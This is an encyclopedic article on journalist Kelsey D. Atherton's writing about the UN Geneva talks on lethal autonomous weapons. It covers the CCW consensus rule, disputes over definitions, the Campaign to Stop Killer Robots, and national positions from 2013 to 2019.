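# Kelsey D. Atherton's coverage of the UN lethal autonomous weapons talks

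## The Geneva talks and the journalist

Kelsey D. Atherton is an American journalist in Albuquerque, New Mexico, who writes about military technology, including drones, robots, communications and nuclear weapons. Since 2013, Atherton has written about weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats at the United Nations call these lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and campaigners call them killer robots. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. Atherton's known articles on the subject are explanation and commentary, and none was reported from the meetings.

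Atherton graduated from Tulane University in 2011 with a degree in political science and began covering defence technology for the magazine Popular Science in February 2013. In Atherton's first week, a memo on targeted killing was released and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, according to the magazine's profile, *Kelsey D. Atherton*. In an article from that first year, Atherton argued against a ban on autonomous weapons. Atherton was a staff writer at the magazine from October 2016 to September 2017, and later spent two years on the staff of C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication, where Atherton also produced a newsletter, Tomorrow Wars. Atherton also blogged for Fifth Domain, Defense News and Military Times, according to the author's note to *Tomorrow Wars volume 1 issue 20* (2020). The New York Times published Atherton's explainer on killer robots in 2018.

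After C4ISRNET, Atherton freelanced, returned to Popular Science and wrote a personal newsletter, Wars of Future Past, which covered Star Wars and newborn care as well as war robots. In November 2023 Atherton gave up freelancing for a full-time job at the Center for International Policy, a think tank, editing its journal of progressive foreign policy. In July 2025 Atherton told the newsletter's subscribers, in *International Policy Journaling*, that payments had stopped indefinitely. Atherton therefore stopped reporting regularly on the beat before the talks reached their latest stage.

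The outlets had different readers, so when Atherton makes a point in one article and leaves it out of another, the reason may be the audience rather than a change of mind. Atherton called Popular Science "venerable-yet-accessible". Many of its readers will never have heard of the Geneva talks, so an article for them has to start with what an autonomous weapon is. C4ISRNET is written for people in the defence industry, who can be expected to know the hardware already and to care about who is buying it. Tomorrow Wars was an attempt to look at the same machines with more attention to the people around them.

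Atherton later described a limit of the beat, "war, robots, and bad futures", in *Letter From The Editor*. Atherton could write about the likely consequences of new weapons, but had to take work elsewhere to explore how people might turn those weapons aside. Arms control talks are an attempt to do that, so they were at the edge of the job.

### How the talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons judged excessively injurious or indiscriminate. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), listed 128 parties in March 2025. The main treaty contains only general provisions. The prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. UNODA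 cites the 1995 laser protocol as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it, which makes it the obvious precedent for people who want LAWS banned in the same way.

If the parties to the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) ever agree on a binding rule on lethal autonomous weapons, it would probably be a sixth protocol. Under Article 8, any party may propose a protocol. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, want a conference on it, the UN Secretary-General must convene one and invite every state, including those outside the treaty. The conference may then agree on a text. The new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and only for states that consent. A government that joins the CCW has to accept only two protocols, which it may choose.

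A majority of the 128 CCW parties, or 65 states, can call such a conference. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, an August 2026 explainer by a former member of the US delegation, judges that enough states probably favour one already. But CCW parties take decisions by consensus, so any one state can stop the conference from adopting anything. The consensus rule comes from practice and has little support in the treaty's text. Article 8 says only that a conference "may agree", without mentioning consensus or setting a voting procedure, and the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refer back to Article 8.

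One reason a state might block a protocol it could decline to join is that agreed texts can affect states that never signed them. Even the non-binding conclusions of the Geneva talks could become customary international law, as Just Security points out. Customary law is unwritten and arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It generally binds states whether or not they have signed anything.

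The discussions began informally. In 2013 the CCW's parties asked their chairperson to convene a meeting of experts on LAWS, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Representatives of 87 countries attended the first, where eighteen experts gave presentations. The chairs reported on these meetings under their own responsibility, so no government had to endorse their reports.

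That changed in December 2016 at the Fifth Review Conference. Review Conferences meet about every five years and decide the treaty's future work; the parties scheduled the seventh for 16 to 20 November 2026. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties established a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS and gave it ten days of meetings for the following year. The group first met in November 2017. Campaigners had reason to welcome this seemingly clerical step because a formal group can produce a text that governments adopt as their own, although every government that has to adopt the text can also influence its wording.

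The "experts" are diplomats, lawyers and military officers who speak for their governments. The group is open to every CCW party, and between 80 and 100 governments usually send delegates, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and all the members of NATO. According to the United Nations' *Meetings and documents*, states outside the treaty, international bodies and non-governmental organisations may attend CCW meetings as observers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes an active part. Observers can argue, circulate papers and talk to delegates in the corridor, but they have no say in the decision.

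The mandate reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of the CCW's annual meeting requires the GGE to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". According to Just Security, delegations negotiate a report line by line, often until very late on the last night, and drop whatever they still haven't agreed on. A government can therefore keep a sentence out of the report by objecting to it until time runs out. Until 2023 the group worked under one-year mandates, so it had to start again the next year on much of what it had dropped.

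Objections can also stop a meeting before it reaches the substance. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, so the meeting went ahead informally. Two years earlier, *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (Acheson, 2022) had complained of consensus "wielded as veto" by the same delegation. Both writers were writing for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace league that belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so their wording is partisan, but the power they describe is real.

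There is still a case for the consensus rule. The treaty's preamble stresses that it is desirable for all states to join, "especially the militarily significant States", and those are the states least likely to stay in a forum where a majority can outvote them on their own weapons. A protocol adopted over the objections of the United States, Russia and China would mainly bind countries that were not building such weapons anyway. One of the main disagreements behind the process is whether such a protocol would still be worth having.

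### What counts as an autonomous weapon

After ten years the GGE has no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, partly because autonomy is something a weapon does, and very different weapons can do it. A landmine or a cluster bomb can be described as a physical object, but an autonomous weapon may be a gun, a missile or a drone, joined to sensors, software and communications links that may be in different places. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, also defines these weapons by what they do. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the directive's definition "functional, not physical". A weapon meets it if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

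The Phalanx shows how awkward that test is. It is a radar-guided, rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980 as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, the radar searches for approaching objects and the computer determines from an object's movement whether it is a threat. The system then aims and fires the gun, and checks whether the target is destroyed before turning to the next one. The US Navy describes the weapon as "autonomously performing" all of this. The crew turn automatic mode on and can turn it off again, but no sailor approves the individual shot. Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for a Navy research centre, that the threat may be seconds from impact and the response has to be faster than human reactions allow.

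The Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's test, and navies have relied on it for decades without much public alarm. It also seems to fit the wording the GGE was considering in August 2026, which covered weapons and connected components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. It is not an isolated case, since a dataset that the political scientist Heather Roff published in 2016 lists 284 weapons systems with autonomous features. No major naval power is going to sign a ban on everything that meets the functional test, because it would cover equipment that navies regard as essential to keeping their crews alive.

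Negotiators could try to forbid only machines that attack people. That would exempt a gun that shoots at missiles, but the Navy also lists aircraft, helicopters and small surface craft among the Phalanx's targets, and those may have people in them. The word "lethal" in the group's title raises a similar problem, and delegations still disagree about whether the definition should include non-lethal weapons. Negotiators could also reserve the term "lethal autonomous weapon" for far more capable machines that nobody has built yet. States could easily accept such a ban, since it would not affect any weapons they already have.

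The remaining approach is to focus less on the machine and more on what the people around it do. Campaigners and a majority of states want the law to require meaningful human control, meaning that a person must effectively control the selection of targets and the use of force. The Phalanx is a hard case here too. Its crew choose when to activate it, over open water and against a narrow class of fast-moving objects, and they can stop it. Someone could reasonably call that control, though a critic could reply that a person who cannot react in time to any particular shot is only supervising. The United States opposes the phrase as a legal requirement, arguing that its meaning varies between states and contexts. The August 2026 draft called instead for "human judgment and control", with the proviso that this need not be constant or direct.

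### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The pressure for a treaty came from outside governments. In a 2007 newspaper article, the roboticist Noel Sharkey warned against machines that make their own decisions about killing. Two years later he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to seek a prohibition. In October 2012 representatives of seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its aim, according to the coalition's own timeline, *The story so far*, was a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Later that year Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 49-page report calling for the same ban. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013, two months after Atherton started at Popular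 Science. By 2024 the coalition, now called simply Stop Killer Robots, had more than 250 member organisations in over 70 countries.

The new coalition was modelled on the campaign against landmines and involved some of the same people. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2011, and the Nobel Women's Initiative, to which she belongs, co-founded the coalition. The landmine campaigners had united many small organisations behind one simple demand, a total ban, and had worked closely with sympathetic governments. They had failed to get that ban through the CCW, whose parties tightened the protocol on mines in 1996 but only outlawed undetectable anti-personnel mines and restricted others. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and in 1997 they concluded the Mine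 Ban Treaty without the United States, Russia or China.

Campaigners see that history as a reason not to treat Geneva as the only place where a treaty could be made. But the analogy has weaknesses. Landmines were cheap and familiar, and they had maimed people in dozens of countries, so the campaign against them could bring survivors to meet ministers. In 2013, campaigners against fully autonomous weapons had to ask governments to give up weapons whose harm was still mostly predicted and whose military value the major powers were still exploring.

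The demand has also become more specific since then. At a UN meeting in New York in 2025, the coalition and its allies argued for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that do not allow meaningful human control. Under those bans, a ship's gun that fires at missiles might well remain legal if the crew can stop it.

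## 2013 to 2017: an early argument against a ban

On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer, asked the UN Human Rights Council for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics". Heyns was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who can advise governments but cannot bind them. He also wanted a panel to study whether existing international law could deal with such weapons. He argued that decisions over life and death in war may require compassion and intuition, and that there would be no going back once robots took part in a war. A few days later, National Geographic (2013) asked Heyns about his concerns, and he first raised the question of whether a robot could tell combatants from civilians.

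Atherton answered the next day in Popular Science, with *UN Expert Worries About Killer Robots, Ignores The Ones That Already Exist*. The existing ones were land mines, which kill when certain conditions are met. They cannot tell a soldier from a civilian or an animal, and they are hard to switch off. A killer robot would work on the same principle, Atherton wrote, but it could take much more into account. Programmers might give it the laws of war and the means to tell armed combatants from unarmed civilians. It might even aim at guns instead of the people holding them. At worst, killer robots could be as indiscriminate as mines, and they would probably be much more sophisticated.

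Atherton argued that legislators should "adapt the law to the technology once it exists" rather than ban it out of fear. The example was the 1986 American law on electronic communications, written when members of Congress had to imagine what email would become. Provisions that made sense to them led to serious weaknesses in privacy and security, and Atherton thought the stakes were much higher with robots that kill. Atherton also argued that efforts to stop the robots would probably fail, and that their "Luddite fear-mongering" would drown out legitimate concerns about the safest way to introduce the technology.

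Heyns had asked for a pause and for a panel to study whether the law is adequate. Atherton reported both requests but argued mainly against a ban, which is a stronger measure. Someone who dislikes hasty legislation might well welcome the panel. There is a case for treating a moratorium as a ban, though Atherton did not make it. The Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, described Heyns's moratorium as lasting until governments had agreed on new international law. If they never agreed, it would never end, and in the meantime nobody would have a working machine to study.

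### Land mines and better machines

A later Popular Science feature, quoted in Roll Call's *Are 'Killer Robots' on the Way?* (2015), also described land mines as "a kind of robot, though a very dumb one". It featured Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who saw a continuum from such devices to future weapons and wanted a ban. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) agreed with Atherton that autonomous weapons already existed, but proposed a definition that requires "conclusions derived from gathered information". A simple mine would probably fall outside this definition, because its trigger gathers very little information and draws no conclusions from it.

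The bigger difficulty for Atherton's argument is the Mine Ban Treaty, which the article does not mention. Governments banned anti-personnel mines largely because of the faults Atherton listed, so if mines are the killer robots that already exist, the obvious precedent is a ban. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the advice to wait until the technology exists, since by Atherton's own account it already does. In Atherton's favour, the treaty's negotiators already knew what mines did.

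A robot could certainly discriminate better than a mine, but it should be compared with a human soldier. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish lawful targets from civilians, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) answers sixteen arguments against a ban, including this one. It argues that recognising a civilian, or a soldier who is trying to surrender, requires judging intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language. It adds that weighing civilian lives against military advantage also takes judgement, in situations that no programmer can foresee.

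That answer relies partly on a forecast that software will never be good enough. This is a weak basis for a permanent ban, and AI has improved enormously since 2016. The point about responsibility has held up better. A machine cannot have criminal intent, and its commander may have neither ordered nor foreseen the attack that killed the wrong people. Victims would have trouble suing, because American law largely protects the government and the contractors who build weapons to its specifications. A more accurate weapon would kill fewer people unlawfully, but it would be just as hard to hold anyone responsible for those deaths.

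Atherton's worst case also seems too mild. A mine stays where someone put it, but a robot that mistakes civilians for fighters could go looking for more of them, and every other robot with the same software might make the same mistake.

### Whether the law should wait

The email example has some merit. The 1986 law allowed the authorities to obtain email stored for more than 180 days without a warrant, which mattered little until people began keeping years of it online. A treaty on autonomous weapons could go wrong in a similar way and would be harder to fix, because the CCW's parties work by consensus and Congress does not. But the email law exposed the people who used email, whereas a needless moratorium on killer robots would leave armies with the weapons they already had.

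The best argument for waiting to ban autonomous weapons is that they might spare civilians. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and some of them kill people they should not. *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that machines do not get tired or suffer combat stress. Israel told the Geneva talks that careful use of autonomous weapons might even promote compliance with the laws of war. If that is right, an early ban would lead to deaths that the weapons would have prevented, and nobody would find out, because nobody would have built them. Atherton only hinted at this argument, comparing robots with mines but not with soldiers.

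Campaigners replied that armies do not confine a weapon to the uses that justified it. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert. Human Rights Watch noted that armies later used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Waiting also makes a ban harder to get, because armies have paid for the weapons and planned around them by the time the harm is clear.

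The CCW's pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers is the most direct counterexample to Atherton's rule that law should follow technology. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic offered that ban as a model for killer robots in a November 2015 report, *Precedent for Preemption*, which appears in Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019). Crootof replied the same month with an essay calling the laser ban "poor precedent", listed in CNAS's *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, a bibliography of the debate. A blinding laser is a device with one specific effect, and armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy, whereas autonomy can go into almost any weapon and some defences are useless without it. Governments can evidently ban a weapon before they have used it, but in 1995 they gave up much less than they would by banning autonomous weapons.

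### The informal talks and the articles of 2015

Governments discussed the question in Geneva within a year of Heyns's speech. At the first informal meeting, in May 2014, many supported meaningful human control, according to Human Rights Watch (2014). Representatives of 90 countries and 30 expert speakers attended the second, in April 2015. Cuba, Ecuador, Pakistan and the Holy See repeated their support for a ban, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine announced theirs. China said it was "better to take precautionary measures than deal with the aftermath".

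No government at that meeting said it was pursuing fully autonomous weapons. By Wareham's account, only the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring them. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans ever to acquire them, but none of the four supported a ban or any other new law. IT Pro's *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts write to the UN* quotes the British explanation that the laws of war already provided "sufficient regulation for this area". Wareham was campaigning for a ban, but drew mostly on statements posted online and notes of the meeting.

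None of Atherton's known articles covers the informal meetings, the Campaign or the scientists' 2015 open letter. Two of them, both published in Popular Science in 2015, discuss think-tank papers on the same problems.

In February Atherton's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* covered a CNAS paper by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. They sorted weapons by the human's role in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon finds a target and waits for a person's approval before firing. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself but a person can stop it from firing again, as with missile defences like the Phalanx. With a human out of the loop, it picks targets and attacks on its own. Atherton thought these categories would help defence planners, lawmakers and human rights groups treat different weapons differently, and called the last kind more threatening. A land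 mine would seem to belong there, since nobody approves the explosion or can easily prevent it.

The September article, *Autonomous Underwater Robots Could Cause Deadly Accidents, Warns UN Think Tank*, covered a paper on autonomous weapons at sea from the UN's disarmament research institute. Radio and satellite signals travel poorly under water, so a robot submarine has to operate more independently than an aerial drone. Atherton highlighted the difficulty of tracking such weapons (sea mines from the Second World War are still a danger), the possible damage to reefs and whales, and the risk of accidents. Atherton wrote that an autonomous machine is more likely than any other weapon to act against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

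Atherton's example of an accident was the Iranian airliner that an American warship equipped with the Aegis missile system shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The example is awkward because the crew misidentified the airliner as an attacking fighter and the captain authorised the launch. It illustrates the danger of people working under pressure with a machine at least as much as the danger of a machine acting alone.

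These articles express more worry than the one from 2013. Atherton wrote all three for the same magazine, so a change of audience does not explain the difference. Atherton did not endorse a ban in 2015 or take back the case against one, but now treated human rights groups as needing a good vocabulary, without mentioning Luddites. Atherton also wanted policymakers to try to understand the weapons before they were in wide use, which is close to the study Heyns had asked for.

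The open letter appeared between the two articles, on 27 July. Common Dreams (2015) reported that more than 1,000 science and technology experts, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, had called for a ban on autonomous weapons and thought such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". They feared an arms race that would make the weapons cheap and common. Associated Press' *New report calls for ban on 'killer robots' amid UN meeting* (2016) quoted them as calling the weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

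Popular Science did cover the letter, in *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, published on 5 August 2015. The article, which the CNAS bibliography attributes to Erik Sofge, takes almost the opposite view to Atherton's. Sofge thought little of the letter itself, or of Musk and Hawking as authorities on AI, but was impressed that leading AI researchers had signed it, including some who had previously complained to Sofge about scaremongering. Sofge wrote "It's embarrassing how wrong I was" about having once argued that campaigners were wasting their time.

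Sofge argued that banning the weapons would do no harm and that waiting might. He asked what would have happened if governments had banned chemical weapons before the First World War, in which they killed between 30,000 and 90,000 people outright. Governments had tried to do so in 1899, when a declaration signed at The Hague prohibited projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany accepted the declaration, but in 1915 it released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders rather than projectiles. This history gives some support to Atherton's doubts about early bans, and it also shows how much depends on a ban's wording.

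Sofge did see how hard a ban would be to draft. One question was whether it would cover drones that attacked only other drones but found their targets in a crowd of civilians. Sofge left that question to researchers such as Heather Roff, who was then compiling her dataset of weapons.

### Russia and the first formal session

MPR News' *Autonomous killer robots in battle* (2016) reported that the third informal meeting, in April 2016, ended with a recommendation to put the subject on the CCW's formal agenda. The Review Conference set up the GGE that December. New Statesman (2017) attributed a delay in the group's talks to states' unpaid fees. Atherton, meanwhile, was writing about North Korean missiles, ransomware and drones. None of the 2017 headlines in Popular Science's archive of Atherton's work are about the UN talks, and Atherton had left the staff by the time the group met in November.

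Russia announced at that first session that it would accept no international ban, moratorium or regulation. In a statement quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, it argued mainly that it was too early to restrict the weapons because no working samples existed, and that restrictions might deprive people of the benefits of autonomous machines because civilian and military systems use the same technology.

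The first reason is close to Atherton's 2013 argument that law should follow technology, though Atherton had said that killer robots already existed. Scharre told Defense One that Russian arms companies were claiming to develop autonomous weapons, which makes it hard to take the statement at face value. Another analyst, Sam Bendett, interpreted it more generously because the Russians were also unsure how such weapons would work in battle.

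Several people who attended also blamed the chair, Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gil. They told Defense One that delegations had come ready to discuss definitions, as the group's mandate required, but that Gil had steered them into a general discussion of AI. They spoke anonymously, and the article includes no reply from Gil.

At the end of 2017, Atherton's forecast that efforts at a ban would probably fail looked sound, but the prediction that talk of a ban would crowd out practical questions did not. Governments at the 2015 meeting had spent much of their time on technical matters, the laws of war and how states should review new weapons, and they had come to Geneva for these discussions largely because of pressure from campaigners.

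## 2018 to 2020: explaining the dispute as the major powers blocked a treaty

On 15 November 2018, six days before the CCW's annual meeting, The New York Times Magazine published Atherton's explainer *Are Killer Robots the Future of War?* It opens with an imagined accident. Estonian and Russian soldiers are patrolling their shared border in the snow, and each patrol has a tracked robot that carries a machine gun and can recognise people and vehicles. An Estonian trips and accidentally fires his rifle. The Russian robot registers the shots as an attack. In less than a second both robots are firing at the humans, and a dozen soldiers are soon dead or injured. Both governments then have to work out what happened, or blame each other.

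This can happen without either robot malfunctioning. The shots are real and the robots hit soldiers, but the mistake lies in how the shots are interpreted. A human guard might have seen the Estonian fall, or waited a moment to see whether anyone fired again. Guards can also panic, so the scenario does not prove that people would have done better, but an officer can order them to stop.

Much of the earlier debate was about whether a robot could tell a soldier from a civilian. A robot that did so perfectly could still start this firefight, and because Estonia belongs to NATO, the firefight could start a war. The scenario also shows why armies might want such fast reactions. A ship's crew leave the Phalanx in automatic mode because a missile may be seconds away. A border patrol normally faces nothing so urgent, unless the patrol opposite has a robot that can fire within a second. Each side then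 has a reason to let its own robot react just as quickly, and neither wants to be the first to give that up. An agreement could help, even one short of a treaty, such as a promise between two neighbours to keep armed robots away from their border.

Atherton then described THeMIS, a small tracked vehicle built by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics, with a turret for machine guns, cameras and software that follows a target. A person controlled it, and Milrem insisted that this would not change, but Atherton argued that the parts for an autonomous version were already there. Russia, China and the United States were working on autonomous platforms, and Britain and Israel already used missiles and drones that could find and attack a radar, vehicle or ship without a human ordering the particular strike. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* describes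 similar American projects, including software for drones that would accompany fighter pilots and destroy air defence radars on their own.

In 2013, when opposing a ban, Atherton told lawmakers to wait until the technology existed. By Atherton's account in 2018, much of it did. It is harder to reconcile Atherton's 2018 statement that using a lethal weapon against combatants "has always been a decision made by a human being" with the earlier article, which described land mines as killer robots that already exist. The person who lays a mine does not decide to kill the particular soldier who steps on it, so the 2018 statement is true only if laying the mine counts as the decision. Sending out an armed robot would then count too, and governments that oppose a treaty could happily accept that.

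C4ISRNET's publisher announced the article in a press release, Gildea's *C4ISRNET's Kelsey Atherton published in New York Times Magazine* (2018). It describes the article as covering the history of the weapons, the moral questions and the arguments on both sides, and quotes Atherton asking under what circumstances militaries "can and should" let machines decide to kill. A campaigner might object that this wording assumes such circumstances exist. But Atherton also called such delegation a "moral leap", a very different tone from the "Luddite fear-mongering" of 2013. An explainer that presents both sides is weak evidence of its author's own view, so the change of tone does not show that Atherton had come to favour a ban.

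Gildea mentions a companion story in C4ISRNET, where Atherton was a staff writer. But Atherton's known work for C4ISRNET and Tomorrow Wars from 2018 to 2020 includes nothing on the GGE, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or national positions in Geneva. Wareham's report on the GGE's April 2018 meeting lists more than fifty English-language items of media coverage, none by Atherton or from C4ISRNET. Perhaps people in the defence industry had little use for news of the meetings, which usually produced little more than an agreement to keep talking.

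### What governments wanted in 2018

Eighty-four countries attended the April meeting. By Wareham's count, Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti brought the number of states backing a ban to 26, and at least 32 wanted new law of some kind. Austria and others proposed that the CCW's parties agree in November to negotiate a binding instrument. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law, and about two dozen states, most of them European, saw no need for it yet. Atherton's article named five countries as developing or already using weapons with autonomous features, and all but China were among the five that rejected new law.

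China told the Campaign that it would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. A country could then build and store the weapons while promising not to use them, so the Campaign put an asterisk beside China's name. China's position has a precedent in the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which campaigners like to cite. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer the lasers but does not mention production.

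The bigger catch was China's narrow definition of an autonomous weapon. Its working paper for the April meeting described a device that nobody can stop once it has started, and that can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, and a version of THeMIS that chose its own targets would fall outside the definition as long as it had an off switch. China could therefore support this ban with very little effect on its own programmes.

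The United States gave its reasons at the group's next meeting, in August, when State Department lawyer Joshua Dorosin said it was "premature to enter into negotiations on a legally binding instrument", or on a political declaration or code of conduct, according to *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (Klare, 2018). Russia's objection in November 2017 had been "the lack of working samples", International Business Times reported. By November 2019, both governments were arguing that existing law was sufficient, according to Wareham.

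These arguments are hard to reconcile. If existing law is sufficient, a treaty will never be needed, but calling a treaty premature implies that one could be appropriate later, and neither government said when. Russia's claim about samples also depends on how the weapons are defined. The Phalanx had been a working sample since 1980 by the Pentagon's test, while under a definition like China's there were no samples and may never be any.

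One argument against a new treaty is that existing law already covers these weapons. The laws of war apply whether a person or a machine picks the target, so using a weapon that cannot meet their standards is already illegal. Campaigners reply that those rules do not clearly require a human to make the decision, and that a treaty should fill that gap.

Atherton's border scenario supports the campaigners' argument, though Atherton did not use it that way in the opening. Russia and Estonia are at peace and the victims are soldiers, so rules that protect civilians in war do little for them. Other laws forbid Russia from attacking Estonia, and Estonia could demand compensation after an attack. A legal review of the robot might have revealed the danger beforehand, but each government reviews its own weapons.

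Klare explained the American position less charitably. He argued that the Trump administration disliked agreements that might constrain the United States, and that senior officials thought leadership in AI and robotics was essential to competing with China and Russia. Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, told a Senate committee in April 2018 that America's competitive edge had "eroded in every domain of warfare" and called for research into advanced autonomous systems. Motives are hard to prove, but Dorosin's list supports Klare's reading, since the United States refused to negotiate even a political declaration, which would not have been legally binding.

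Klare also wrote that American policy requires a human operator "in the loop" before a weapon fires, which overstates the policy. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and a commander might satisfy it by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then finds its own targets. The policy therefore left the Americans some freedom, which they had reason to protect in Geneva.

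France and Germany led a group of states that opposed a binding instrument but wanted a political declaration on the need for human control over deadly force. Such a declaration could have been a first step towards a treaty, but the Campaign feared it would be a convenient substitute for one. In a briefing note, it urged states to resist any measure that fell short of binding law.

### The August 2018 principles

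The GGE met again from 27 to 31 August. Surber (2018), in *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues*, counted more than 82 countries at the meeting. According to Klare, nearly all of them opposed deploying fully autonomous weapons, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that a majority called for a binding instrument. Jody Williams told VOA News (2018) that Russia was at the forefront of the countries blocking one, which included the United States. Because the group works by consensus, it could recommend only that governments keep exploring their options.

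The meeting did produce some text that everyone accepted. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) contains ten "possible guiding principles". One is that international humanitarian law, or the laws of war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Another is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. A third is that the discussions should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, which had been one of Russia's worries the year before.

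The principle on accountability covers developing a weapon as well as deploying and using it, but it does not make arms makers liable when a robot kills the wrong people. States must ensure accountability under the international law that already applies, but the principle does not specify who would answer for a faulty weapon or in which court. Most international law binds governments, and a victim would normally need a national law to sue a manufacturer. American law, as Human Rights Watch had pointed out, largely protects the government's weapons contractors. A state could cite the principle in support of a law on manufacturers' liability, but it is not obliged to pass one.

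None of the ten principles is binding. The group affirmed them without prejudging later discussions, so a government could accept them and still oppose a treaty. In November 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed an expanded list of eleven, which gave the principles more political weight but no legal force.

Both sides could use the principles. In her *Statement on the Way Forward* at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2018, Wareham (2018) thanked the chair for a "substantive outcome" and quoted the principle on human responsibility. Campaigners could argue that people responsible for a weapon need to be able to control it. The United States and Russia could point to the principle that existing law applies fully and ask what a treaty would add. The wording allows both arguments because responsibility is different from control. A commander can be responsible for a robot that fires too quickly for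 anyone to stop it, as both commanders in Atherton's scenario presumably would be.

### From ten days to seven

The annual meeting of 21 to 23 November 2018 could have approved negotiations. According to the Arms Control Association, it failed to move the issue forward, mainly because of opposition from Russia and a few other countries. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit organisation that supports a ban, reported that five states said they could not support a treaty. It also reported that Russia alone had forced the others to cut the 2019 talks from ten days to seven.

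To do this, Russia only had to withhold its agreement to a timetable, which left the other governments to accept seven days or risk having none. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) blamed the consensus rule for producing "lowest-common denominator decisions". The rule made Russia's tactic possible. A majority vote would have restored the three days, but it would not have made Russia or the United States join a treaty.

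The parties scheduled five of the seven days for March 2019 and two for August. Ninety states took part in March. Wareham (2019) told the chair that draft text had helped delegates focus, but complained that the documents only summarised what they had said. In August, delegates argued until the early morning, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia, United States attempt to legitimize killer robots*, and still could not agree on the kind of outcome the campaign wanted. Jordan became the 29th country to back a ban. Two days was very little time to negotiate a report line by line, but Russia and the United States objected to the substance, and three more days would probably not have changed that.

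Breaking Defense (2019) reported in August that Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, had also criticised the Campaign, telling a conference that it was fighting the wrong thing in a way that would hinder legitimate military uses of AI. He called its approach "extraordinarily unethical". Work thought the United States should cooperate with Russia and China to prevent "destabilizing" systems, and he most feared an AI that largely ran a country's nuclear strike forces. Wareham replied by email from Geneva with the old saying that opponents first ignore a cause, then mock it, then fight it, and then lose.

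Her reply was good-humoured but did not answer Work's point. He was right that a ban on robots with machine guns might leave nuclear command untouched. But governments could restrict both, and a small weapon can be destabilising too. In Atherton's scenario, robots with nothing larger than machine guns bring Russia and a NATO member into a firefight.

The campaigners were gaining support elsewhere. In September 2019 dozens of foreign ministers, including those of France and Germany, endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons at the UN in New York. On 11 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to kill without human intervention "politically unacceptable and morally despicable". By then Namibia had become the thirtieth country to call for a ban. The Campaign's list of states opposed to new law shrank from twelve in May 2018 to eight in October 2019,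 as Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden came off it. This made no difference under the consensus rule, because Russia and the United States were still among the eight.

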